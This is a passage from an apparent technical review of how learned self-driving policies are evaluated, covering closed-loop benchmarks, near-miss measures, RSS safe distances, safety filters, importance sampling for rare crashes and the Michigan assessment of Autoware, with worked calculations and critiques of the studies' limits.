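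*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu et al., 2026) used the same benchmark to study a stronger policy, trained for 100 billion steps with varied driving styles. In 8,000 runs on the difficult scenes, the policy reached its goal in 68.4%. Its main weakness was waiting too long, and it ran out of time in 23.1% of runs. It caused a collision in 3.8%, was in a collision caused by another driver in 4.5%, and left the road in 0.2%.

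Wei and colleagues then trained the policy on its own failures. They rewound each failed run to an earlier moment and let the policy retry in styles from cautious to aggressive. They kept a retry only if it succeeded, caused no new or earlier collision for anyone else, and succeeded again with different random choices. The resulting policy completed 46% of the runs that had timed out, compared with 5% for a policy given the same amount of extra ordinary self-play. Training on failures lowered the at-fault collision rate from 3.75% to 2.57%, but extra self-play alone lowered it further, to 2.17%.

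Some of the benchmark's traffic is familiar to this policy, because the original policy's network drives the other cars in four of the eight kinds of traffic. But the improvement wasn't limited to familiar traffic. The gains over extra self-play were largest in kinds that the network doesn't drive: 10.0 points in replayed traffic, 8.8 in IDM traffic and 8.7 among SMART cars.

### Why open-loop scores can mislead

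An open-loop test never executes the plan, so it avoids the choice of background traffic, but its results can be a poor guide to how well a model drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues found that two models with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues found a basic mismatch between forecasting a human driver's path and driving well. Similarly, in the comparison of eight newer methods described earlier, an open-loop collision score predicted closed-loop success only weakly.

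One reason is that errors compound, as described earlier. Suppose a policy drifts 2 cm to the left every tenth of a second. In an open-loop test of its next action, each step starts from the human driver's recorded position, so the error is always 2 cm. In a closed-loop test, each step starts where the last one ended, so the car is 1 m off course after five seconds.

Average error also gives every moment the same weight. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies by imitation alone and measured how often their choices came close to the human driver's. With 30 minutes of data, 87% of the choices were close, and the policy completed 37% of scenarios in replayed traffic. With 30 hours, 95% were close, and it completed 67%. The open-loop scores ranked the policies correctly here, but the policy that scored 95% still failed in a third of the 9-second episodes. Each episode has about 90 choices,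 so at that score four or five would miss. Most of these misses must be harmless, and the average can't show which ones cause a crash.

Open-loop scores also penalise good driving that differs from the recording. The self-play policy with 30 minutes of human data was on average 5.9 m from where the human driver had been at the same moment, yet it rarely caused a collision. In a merge, a policy that safely enters the gap behind B instead of the one in front has a much larger error than a policy that follows the human driver's path but 1 m closer to B.

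Closed-loop tests solve these problems only if the traffic is demanding. Dauner and colleagues' PDM can't change lanes, yet it scores 92 out of 100 on a widely used closed-loop benchmark with IDM traffic. A high score on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a policy merges well.

### What would show that a result transfers

Researchers can start by varying how willing the other drivers are to yield, from always to never, and plotting collisions and timeouts at each level. Saxena and colleagues tested three levels of cooperation. A full curve would be more useful, because anyone who measured how often drivers yield at a particular junction could use it to estimate the collision and timeout rates there. The Tartu policy sometimes relied too much on others to cooperate, so its results would probably worsen sharply as other drivers yielded less.

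The test should also include kinds of drivers that were not used to train or tune the policy. Changing a few IDM settings isn't enough, because every version still reacts only to the car ahead. Researchers should report the worst result as well as the average, since a policy that does well on average may still do badly in one kind of traffic it may meet on the road.

Sensor error needs its own test. In BehaviorBench, the ego vehicle can see everything around it, and the human-data study by Cornelisse and colleagues uses clean recorded positions. If the ego vehicle's position data is 0.2 seconds old and its software doesn't correct for the delay, it misplaces a car moving at 5 m/s by 1 m, which is all the room the ego vehicle had at each end in the earlier merge. The position errors that Makantasis and colleagues tested did little harm, but the cars in their test were more than 40 m apart.

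The strongest evidence would come from a simulator whose crash rates match those on real roads. Current learned traffic is far from matching them. Suppose a 9-second scenario contains ten cars that each drive 90 m. If 5% of scenarios include a collision, that is one collision per 18 km of driving, more than 1,000 times the human rate cited for San Francisco. A policy's collision rate in such traffic can still help compare it with other policies, but it doesn't predict the policy's collision rate on real roads.

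Comparing simulators with each other can't replace checking them against real roads. *SPACeR* scored 38 planners in replayed traffic, among its own learned agents and among a rival set of learned agents. The planners' scores matched their replay scores less closely with *SPACeR*'s agents than with the rival agents. The study takes this as a sign that its agents are more realistic, because replayed cars can't react. That may be right, but badly simulated drivers would also produce scores that differ from replay. To find out, researchers would have to check which simulator best predicts how the same planners perform on real roads. A simulation built at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, takes a step in this direction by calibrating its traffic to real crash data.

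## Can near misses and safety margins stand in for collisions?

A simulated test may need thousands of episodes to record a few dozen collisions. Near misses are far more common, so researchers often count those instead. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, measures how close other vehicles come to a merging car, because collisions are rare in short simulations. A measure that stands in for collisions is called a surrogate safety measure. It is useful only if policies with fewer near misses also have fewer collisions, which is less certain in a queue than on an open road.

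### Four common measures

Suppose one car is following another. Let s be the gap between their bumpers and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing.

- **Time to collision** is s/Δv, the time until the cars touch if neither changes speed. If the gap isn't closing, it is infinite.
- **Required deceleration** is Δv²/(2s), the braking that the rear car needs to avoid contact if the front car holds its speed.
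- **Post-encroachment time** is t₂ − t₁, where t₁ is the moment one car leaves a spot on the road and t₂ the moment the next car reaches it.
- **Minimum gap** is the smallest value of s during the episode.

If a car driving at 10 m/s is 10 m behind a car driving at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the required deceleration is 1.25 m/s².

Neither measure allows for what the front car might do next. When two cars drive at 5 m/s with a 2 m gap, the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Suppose the front car then brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower takes 1 second to react before braking equally hard. After t seconds the gap has shrunk by 3t² metres, so the cars touch after 0.82 seconds. By then the front car has almost stopped and the follower hasn't started braking, so the impact speed is 4.9 m/s. Time to collision drops to 1 second only about half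 a second before the impact.

Post-encroachment time does give a warning here. The follower reaches each spot 0.4 seconds after the leader leaves it. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower must react within 0.4 seconds to avoid a crash.

### False alarms in queues

Post-encroachment time gives the same warning for every car in the queue. If a study counts any value below 1 second as a near miss, a car following at 5 m/s with a gap of less than 5 m has a near miss all the time. The count then mostly measures traffic density. It also penalises a policy for merging at all, since a car that waits on the ramp has no near misses.

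A fixed threshold for time to collision has a similar problem. At a given time to collision τ, the required deceleration is Δv/(2τ), where Δv is the closing speed. With τ = 1.4 seconds, a car closing at 10 m/s has to brake hard, at 3.6 m/s², but a car closing at 1 m/s has to brake at only 0.36 m/s², as drivers do whenever they roll up to the car ahead in stop-and-go traffic.

*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison to other encounters in the same conditions. In a slow queue where 30% of gaps are below 2 m, the chance that ten gaps are all at least 2 m is only 3%, so a 2 m gap is normal. In traffic where 1% of gaps are that short, the chance is 90%, so a 2 m gap is unusual. This comparison removes most false alarms, but a gap that is normal for a queue can still be too short for an emergency stop, as the example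 above shows.

### From near misses to crash rates

Extreme value methods estimate how often crashes happen from how close the near misses come. Researchers take the smallest time to collision in each encounter and put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher values are more dangerous and zero is a crash. They keep the encounters above a threshold u, such as −1.5 seconds, and fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The probability that one of these encounters ends in a crash is then:

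R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the near misses spread beyond the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rarer. The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose σ is 0.3 seconds and a junction has 5,000 such near misses a year:

| ξ | Chance that a near miss ends in a crash | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in 315 | 16 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
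| −0.15 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| −0.20 | none | 0 |

According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), the approach has the advantages that it needs no accident records and doesn't assume a fixed number of near misses per crash. It does assume that behaviour changes smoothly enough for researchers to extrapolate to events they haven't observed. This is plausible if a crash is a near miss that went slightly worse. But if a learned policy brakes well for ordinary cars and doesn't react to an unusual trailer, it may crash into the trailer without ever having had a near miss.

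Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the approach on five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated one hour of traffic at each junction five times, with volumes matching a weekday morning peak. Some simulations used the Wiedemann model, a set of car-following rules, with default settings. Others used a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Cars at junctions approach each other at angles, so Liu and colleagues measured the distance between their outlines along the direction of their relative motion and divided it by their relative speed. They compared the predicted crash rates with police records of crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023.

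Near misses in the learned traffic gave predictions consistent with the police records. Those in the rule-based traffic gave no meaningful predictions, presumably because nobody had calibrated the rules to these junctions. The learned traffic also produced some crashes, but predictions based directly on them were poor. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because recordings of human driving contain plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes for a network to learn from. A simulator's near misses may therefore be more reliable than its collisions.

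This is encouraging, but five junctions is a small sample, and agreement with police records can be easy to achieve. If a junction had three crashes in three years, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, so any prediction in that range would agree with the records. The study also concerns crashes between human drivers, so it doesn't show that a learned driving policy's near misses predict its crashes.

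### When the surrogate improves and collisions don't

Near-miss measures and collision rates often rank policies the same way when researchers compare them in one simulator. The merging policy of Teng and colleagues, for example, had the fewest crashes and the largest minimum time to collision at all three traffic densities. The rankings match less reliably when engineers build the near-miss measure into the system they are testing.

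Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained a policy to keep a risk score low, based on the predicted paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. They also added a shield that predicts five steps ahead and replaces any action expected to lead to a collision. At the highest of three traffic densities, the shield lowered the average risk score from 0.23 to 0.02, but collisions rose from 1 to 4 in 400 episodes. Across all three densities, the policy had 5 collisions in 1,200 episodes without the shield and 8 with it. A final version, with both the shield and a different learning method, had 5.

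These counts are too small to show that the shield made the policy less safe. But they also don't show the large drop in collisions that a reader would expect from the risk score alone. This is probably because the score and the shield both rely on predicted motion, so the remaining collisions are the ones that the predictions miss. The cars started at 17 to 27 m/s and were at least 8.5 m apart, so the traffic was not a jam.

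### A distance that prevents rear-end collisions

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that counts of "almost an accident" track real accidents in difficult, rare cases. Working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a car can provably follow. The rules are mathematical versions of common-sense duties, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. They are meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision, but no rule can keep it out of every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars beside it steer into it.

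The safe distance behind another car is:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car brakes at B until it stops, and the rear car accelerates at a for its response time ρ before braking at b.

For two cars at 5 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 2.5 + 0.25 + 4.5 − 1.6, or about 5.7 m. If the gap is shorter, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again.

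The proof works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the required braking is by definition enough to prevent contact, and the rear car brakes until it has either stopped or returned to a safe distance. The same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement and show that if every car on a multi-lane road follows the rules, no two cars collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the safe distances for two cars driving in the same direction or towards each other.

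The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. For example, if the front car hits something and stops instantly, the rear car, 5.7 m behind, may have sped up to 6 m/s before it brakes, and it then hits the front car at about 3.5 m/s. A higher B covers more such cases but makes the safe distance longer. With an infinite B, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

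### What the distance means for a merge

In the merge worked out earlier, the cars in the slow lane are 2 m apart at 5 m/s. With the settings above, a 2 m gap is safe only up to 1.9 m/s, so the cars are already much closer than the safe distance.

To merge at 5 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 5.7 m between itself and car A ahead, and another 5.7 m between itself and car B behind. Including the ego vehicle's own 4 m, the gap between A and B has to be 15.4 m. If B slows to 4 m/s, as before, opening this gap takes about 14 seconds and 72 m of ramp, compared with 5 seconds and 25 m when the ego vehicle accepts 1 m at each end. After the merge, another 4 m car can cut into the 5.7 m ahead of the ego vehicle. If one does, the ego vehicle has to drop back again.

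The formula gives a shorter distance, 2.0 m, if the ego vehicle responds in 0.3 seconds and can brake as hard as the car ahead, at 8 m/s². But this applies only to the gap in front of the ego vehicle. The driver of B still has human reaction times and would have very little time to respond if the ego vehicle made an emergency stop.

RSS allows the ego vehicle to make others slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver changes lanes only when nobody else has to adjust, because a car driven that way would block traffic. A car may join from a side road if the car with priority can stop in time, which they call "crucial in dense traffic". When the ego vehicle is beside B, it can edge towards the lane marking until it reaches the minimum safe sideways distance. It then has to stop moving sideways unless B makes room. If B never does, the ego vehicle waits at the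 end of the ramp.

*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenes, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It also points out that a driver who can't avoid a crash by braking alone may avoid it by also steering. That is true on an open road, but in a jam another car is often in the space the driver would steer into.

### Filters that check every action

A safety filter is a program that checks each action the learned policy proposes and changes any that would break a safety rule. The filter's guarantees depend on its assumptions about other drivers.

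*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares planners that make different assumptions about other cars at a simulated junction. A planner that assumed other cars would hold their speed collided because it didn't anticipate that a human-driven car would turn right. A planner that prepared for the worst case was safe, but it waited until the junction was completely clear. In dense traffic, that may take a long time.

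An older experiment found that worst-case assumptions can even cause collisions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, put two safeguards on a car that followed hand-written rules on a simulated motorway among aggressive drivers. One safeguard prepared for the worst that nearby cars might do. The other simulated many possible futures and intervened only if the driving policy seemed likely to crash and another action looked safer. In 15,000 runs each, of up to 30 seconds, the results were:

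| Safeguard | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 66 | 96.3 | about 6 |
| Simulated futures | 43 | 51.0 | about 340 |

If the safeguards were equally good, a difference in collisions this large would occur by chance 3 to 4% of the time. Cao and colleagues explain that the worst-case safeguard gave up some lane changes that might have avoided a collision. In a separate comparison where the safeguards could only brake, one based on the RSS distance had 61 collisions and the one that simulated futures had 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

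The 61 collisions are consistent with the RSS proof, because cars sometimes cut in suddenly and then braked hard. A car behind one of these doesn't start at a safe distance, and under RSS the driver who cut in is responsible. The collisions do show how many can remain when a safeguard covers only the distance to the car ahead. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It didn't involve a learned driving policy, and the traffic was light, with at most 20 cars per kilometre of lane.

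Recent filters have eliminated collisions in some denser simulations. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tests a learned controller at a junction in 100 cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, the controller collided in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter it had no collisions, though the filter intervened in some cases that would have ended well without it. By the earlier calculation, 100 cases without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

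### A filter with a proof

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) prove that their filter prevents collisions under stated assumptions. Ten times a second, the filter calculates what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route after the action the policy proposes. If all vehicles would stop without touching each other or the lane boundary, and without using up the safety margin too fast, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it looks for a similar action that passes the check. If it can't find one, the vehicle brakes, which is safe because the filter already checked that braking plan in the previous step.

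Many earlier filters of this type look only one step ahead. They can allow a car to reach a position where no available braking or steering is enough. Xu and colleagues compared the filters on simulated maps of a real roundabout, with 16 vehicles, and a real junction, with 12. They deliberately used policies that collide often:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Times a vehicle had to fall back on braking, per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
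|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – |
| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | not reported |
| A shield that either accepts the action or brakes | 0 | 65.7 |
| The filter of Xu and colleagues | 0 | 3.3 |

In a further test on the roundabout, the filter also prevented all collisions when up to 50 vehicles were on it, enough to congest it. The test covered only 50 simulated seconds for each number of vehicles.

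The proof assumes that the vehicles move exactly as a simplified model of a car predicts, that they start from positions where a collision is still avoidable, and that every vehicle runs the filter and shares its position, speed and route by radio without delay. The third assumption excludes ordinary traffic. In the merge, B would be a cooperating machine that has announced its route, so there would be little question of whether it would yield. Xu and colleagues leave traffic with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

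They also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on the roundabout with filtered vehicles. There were no collisions in 115 km of driving, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because the filtered vehicles entered the roundabout in smaller gaps. A filtered vehicle was more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle that was more than 1.4 seconds away, while the threshold for human drivers was 3.9 seconds. In one case, a circulating vehicle with the right of way had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s.

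A near-miss count would probably make these vehicles look more dangerous than the human drivers, because they kept smaller gaps. That would be misleading if every vehicle ran the filter. But if the circulating vehicle had a human driver who wasn't expecting anyone to pull out, the near-miss count would be a better guide to safety than the proof.

### What a proof leaves to test

If the proof's assumptions hold, engineers don't have to drive millions of miles to check for the collisions it rules out. Even if each of the ten policies that Xu and colleagues used drove all 115 km, 1,150 km without a collision would only show a rate below about one collision per 380 km, so nearly all the confidence comes from the proof. The proof also applies to any policy, so engineers can retrain the policy without starting again, as long as the filter stays the same.

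Engineers still have to find out how often the assumptions fail. Suppose the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit B once every 10,000 km, and one in 50 of these events leads to a collision. The collision rate is then one per 500,000 km. Measuring that rate directly to within 20% takes about 48 million km of driving. Measuring how often drivers brake harder than B takes about 1 million km. Ordinary cars with recorders can supply that data before the driverless car exists. The one-in-50 figure would have to come from simulation or track tests. Near misses are most useful as direct evidence that a particular assumption has failed.

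Sensors need separate evidence, because a filter can't keep a safe distance from a car the sensors miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatal accident per billion hours and propose at least two independent sensing systems, which they say engineers can validate with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. The arithmetic is roughly right if the systems are independent. If each fails dangerously once in 30,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and 100,000 hours without a failure are enough to support the rate for each. But if heavy rain or glare makes the second system fail in 1% of the cases where the first one does, the combined rate is about 300 times the target.

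The proofs also don't guarantee that the car makes progress, since stopping is always a permitted response. In the convoy study described earlier, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, the car with the shield abandoned merges that would otherwise have ended in collisions, so researchers still have to count completed merges.

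## How can rare collisions be measured without driving billions of miles?

Researchers have to wait for a dangerous cut-in to happen on the road, but in a simulator they control the other cars and can stage one once every hundred episodes. The policy then crashes far more often than it would in natural traffic, but researchers can correct the count if they know how much more common they made the cut-ins. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

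### Weighting each crash

Let P(x) be the probability of an episode x in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered test. Each episode gets the weight P(x)/q(x), so an episode that is ten times as likely in the test as in natural traffic counts one tenth as much. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the crash episodes, divided by the total number of test episodes.

Take a cut-in that happens once per million episodes in natural traffic and once per hundred in the test:

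1. An episode with the cut-in has a weight of (1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/100), or 1/10,000.
2. Among 10,000 test episodes, about 100 contain the cut-in. Say 30 of these end in a crash and no other episode does.
3. The weights of the crashes add up to 30 × 1/10,000, or 0.003.
4. Dividing by 10,000 episodes gives a natural crash rate of 3 in 10 million.

A direct calculation gives the same crash rate. One natural episode in a million has a cut-in, and the ego vehicle crashes in 30% of cut-ins, so it crashes in 3 of every 10 million natural episodes. Recording 30 crashes in natural traffic would take about 100 million episodes.

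### Altering one car at a time

Real traffic is harder to handle than a single cut-in because many cars act every second. An episode's weight is the product of the weights of all the altered actions, so if researchers alter many cars for a long time, the episode weights differ by enormous factors and the estimate is mostly noise.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore alter the behaviour of only one car at a time, and only when that car could endanger the ego vehicle. They point out that about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American traffic in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. Altering one car at a time may work less well in a queue. Their highway test counts only crashes between the ego vehicle and another car, so if car B brakes for a merging ego vehicle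 and car C hits B, the crash isn't included in the rate.

The researchers first simulated natural traffic using recordings of Michigan drivers on highways. Every second, each simulated driver chooses among 33 actions (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), picking each about as often as human drivers did in the same situation. For each possible action of a nearby car, the program multiplies the action's natural probability by the probability that it leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. It adds up these products to get the car's criticality, then alters the behavior of the car with the highest total.

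To estimate the chance of a crash, the program has to predict how the ego vehicle would react. Testers usually don't know how a policy works inside, so Feng and colleagues make this prediction with a surrogate model that combines the Intelligent Driver Model with rules for changing lanes.

For example, a car to the left of the ego vehicle might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in during the next second, and a cut-in might cause a crash 20% of the time. That car's criticality is 0.00002. The car ahead might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, and hard braking might cause a crash 1% of the time. Its criticality is only 0.00001, so the program changes the behavior of the car on the left.

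The altered car behaves naturally with probability ε and otherwise picks from its dangerous actions. With ε = 0.5, its chance of cutting in rises from 0.0001 to about 0.5, so a cut-in has a weight of about 0.0002. Staying in its lane becomes half as likely, so that action has a weight of about 2. Because the car sometimes behaves naturally, no single action has a weight above 1/ε, and the test can still include actions that the surrogate model wrongly classifies as harmless.

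Feng and colleagues tested two simulated drivers in runs of 400 m. One followed hand-written rules similar to the surrogate model, and the other was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They counted how many runs it took to bring the margin of error down to 30% of the estimated crash rate:

| | Rule-based driver | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distance between crashes | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
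| Runs needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs needed in altered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

Feng and colleagues altered only about 1.5% of the nearby cars' manoeuvres, and the learned policy crashed in 4.6% of the altered runs. After weighting, this corresponds to one crash in about 6 million natural runs. They checked the weighting by also simulating the natural traffic. The weighted rates agreed with the natural rates, within the margin of error, for all five types of crash.

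This is strong evidence that the arithmetic works, but the speed-up varies. In ten repeats of the altered test at each of three values of ε, the learned policy needed between 2,270 and 9,400 runs on average, a 15,000- to 62,000-fold reduction. For the rule-based driver, the reduction was about 240- to 390-fold. The traffic was also far from congested, with each lane carrying about 1,360 cars an hour, or one every 80 m or so at 30 m/s.

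The same research group continued this work in a 2023 paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The group's newest study builds on both papers and moves from highways to city streets.

### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

Henry Liu, who co-wrote the 2021 study, and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published the new work in two parts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team needed simulated human drivers to crash as often as real ones. Because recordings of human driving contain so few crashes, they added human error by hand.

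At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. A driver who overlooks someone may cut in dangerously, run a red light or enter a roundabout at the wrong moment. The errors are based on an American survey of crash causes, in which the critical reason was a recognition error in 41% of crashes, a decision error in 33%, poor control of the car in 11% and sleep in 7%.

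The researchers then adjust how often each error occurs until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones. They assume that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. If A is the number of crashes of type k that error i causes and I is the factor by which they scale that error, the simulated frequency of each crash type is:

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ

A program picks the factors that minimise the total difference from the recorded frequencies. In an invented example, overlooking the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end crashes and 0.2 side crashes per million miles, while overlooking a car alongside causes 0.8 side crashes. The recorded rates are 1.5 rear-end and 0.9 side crashes. Scaling the first error by 1.5 gives 1.5 rear-end crashes, which matches the record, and 0.3 side crashes. The other 0.6 side crashes must come from the second error, so its factor is 0.75. Because the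 assumption holds only for small changes, the researchers limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment.

After this tuning, the simulated humans had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The mix of crash types was also close to that of Ann Arbor, where the university is. This agreement mostly shows that the tuning worked. An independent check would compare the simulation with road data on something the researchers hadn't tuned. They plotted traffic density, speeds and waiting times at traffic lights, but had no road data to compare these with. For congested traffic, the most important missing comparison is how often drivers make room for a merging car.

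### Autoware's crash rate

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware uses separate modules for tasks such as prediction and planning, so it isn't a single learned driving policy. But the test doesn't use any information about the system's internal design, so it would work the same way for a learned policy.

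The system drove around a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test site, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The researchers gave it the true positions of all other road users, so the results don't include perception errors. They ran about 3,500 tests, each ending in a crash or a completed lap. This took 936 hours on cloud computers.

Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The crashes included head-on, rear-end, angle and sideswipe collisions. The study also groups them into four bands by the speed difference at impact, from below 5 mph to above 15 mph. Its text gives neither the number of crashes nor a margin of error. This hardly affects the conclusion about Autoware, because even if the true rate were ten times lower, it would still be about 100 times the human rate.

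But researchers don't need importance sampling for a system this unsafe. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, by the earlier calculation, and Autoware would crash that many times in about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving. A system as safe as a human driver would need 32 million miles. The 2021 study showed that the method can measure such low rates on a simulated highway, but the Autoware result doesn't show that the method can measure them on city streets.

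The laps also exposed faults that the researchers hadn't known to look for. When another car slightly encroached on Autoware's path while entering a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path, hit a software error and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of test cases would probably have missed it. The researchers reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it.

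Another fault was in Autoware's prediction module, which ignores traffic lights. On a green light, Autoware stopped in the junction because it predicted that a crossing car would run the red light. A third fault caused crashes, because when Autoware had priority, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. The first two faults made Autoware freeze, which a crash rate doesn't capture.

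Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware in a real Lincoln MKZ on the Mcity track. The other cars existed only in a simulation, which exchanged positions with the real car, so the researchers could test dangerous situations without risking a real collision. They report that several laps produced a variety of crashes, consistent with the simulation, but they don't give a crash rate. In one crash, a simulated car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it. These laps test the real car's steering and braking, but they use the same simulated drivers, so they can't show whether those drivers are realistic.

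### How far to trust the estimate

Feng and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many repetitions, but only for the traffic model that supplies P(x). In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the natural crash rate is 3 in a million, not 3 in 10 million.

If the model gives an action zero probability, the test never includes it. In the 2021 highway model, every lane change takes one second and drivers choose their actions independently of each other, so no driver can edge towards the next lane, watch for a response and move back, as the ego vehicle did when negotiating with car B in the earlier merge.

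If researchers assume the wrong frequency for refusals to yield, they can at least correct it without repeating the test. Say they run 10,000 merges and make B refuse to yield in half of them. The ego vehicle crashes in 100 of the 5,000 merges where B refuses, and in none of the others. At a junction where 1% of drivers refuse, each crash is weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated rate is 2 crashes per 10,000 merges. At a junction where 10% refuse, the weight is 0.2 and the estimated rate is 20 per 10,000.

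Making the dangerous case common doesn't provide much evidence about the ordinary case, where B yields, which makes up 99% of merges at the first junction. Even with no crashes in the example's 5,000 ordinary merges, the crash rate in such merges could still be as high as 6 per 10,000, three times the total estimate for the first junction.

A rare failure in ordinary driving can badly distort the result. In the earlier cut-in example, each of the 9,900 episodes without a cut-in has a weight of about 1.01. If the policy also crashes in one ordinary episode out of 100,000, for a reason nobody anticipated, its true crash rate is about 1 in 100,000, or 34 times the estimate of 3 in 10 million. The test has a 91% chance of missing such a crash. If it does record one, that crash contributes over 300 times as much as the other 30 combined, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 10,000, which is ten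 times too high. Only the average over many such tests would be close to the true rate.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal this problem, because researchers calculate it from the weights observed so far, and it stays small until the first heavily weighted crash occurs. The problem is especially likely with learned policies, which may fail in situations that a surrogate model would handle easily. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method's efficiency depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the system under test.

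Researchers can show how serious the problem is by reporting the effective number of crashes, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each crash. If 99 of 100 recorded crashes have a weight of 0.000001 and the other has a weight of 0.001, the effective number is about 1.2, because that one crash supplies 91% of the estimated rate. They can also check that the weights of all episodes, including those without a crash, average about 1. If the average is much lower, the test has probably missed some rare episodes with large weights.

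Readers can't make these checks for Autoware from the published formulas. Liu and colleagues set ε to 3,000 and say this follows the 2021 study, but in that study ε is a probability between 0 and 1. At 3,000, their printed formula for the altered behaviour doesn't produce probabilities. This may only be a notation error, but every weight depends on q(x), so readers can't tell how the researchers weighted Autoware's crashes.

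### Fourteen basic competencies

The Michigan study also includes a behavioral competency test, similar to a human driving test. It covers 14 situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, with 783 cases in total. Each case has a fixed starting position and speed. For most situations, the researchers graded cases by how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake or accelerate, compared with what human drivers do. They left out trivial cases and cases where no car could avoid a collision. Autoware drove each case three times and passed a situation only if it had no collisions in any run.

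It passed 6 of the 14. An earlier version of the study, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also reports six passes, but not the same six:

| Situation | 2025 | 2026 | Runs with a collision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | fail | pass | 0% |
| Following a car | pass | pass | 0% |
| A car drifts over from the next lane | fail | pass | 0% |
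| An oncoming car drifts over | fail | fail | 71.2% |
| An oncoming car turns left across the ego vehicle's path | fail | fail | 55.6% |
| The ego vehicle turns left across traffic | pass | fail | 2.6% |
| Another car turns right in front of the ego vehicle | fail | fail | 2.8% |
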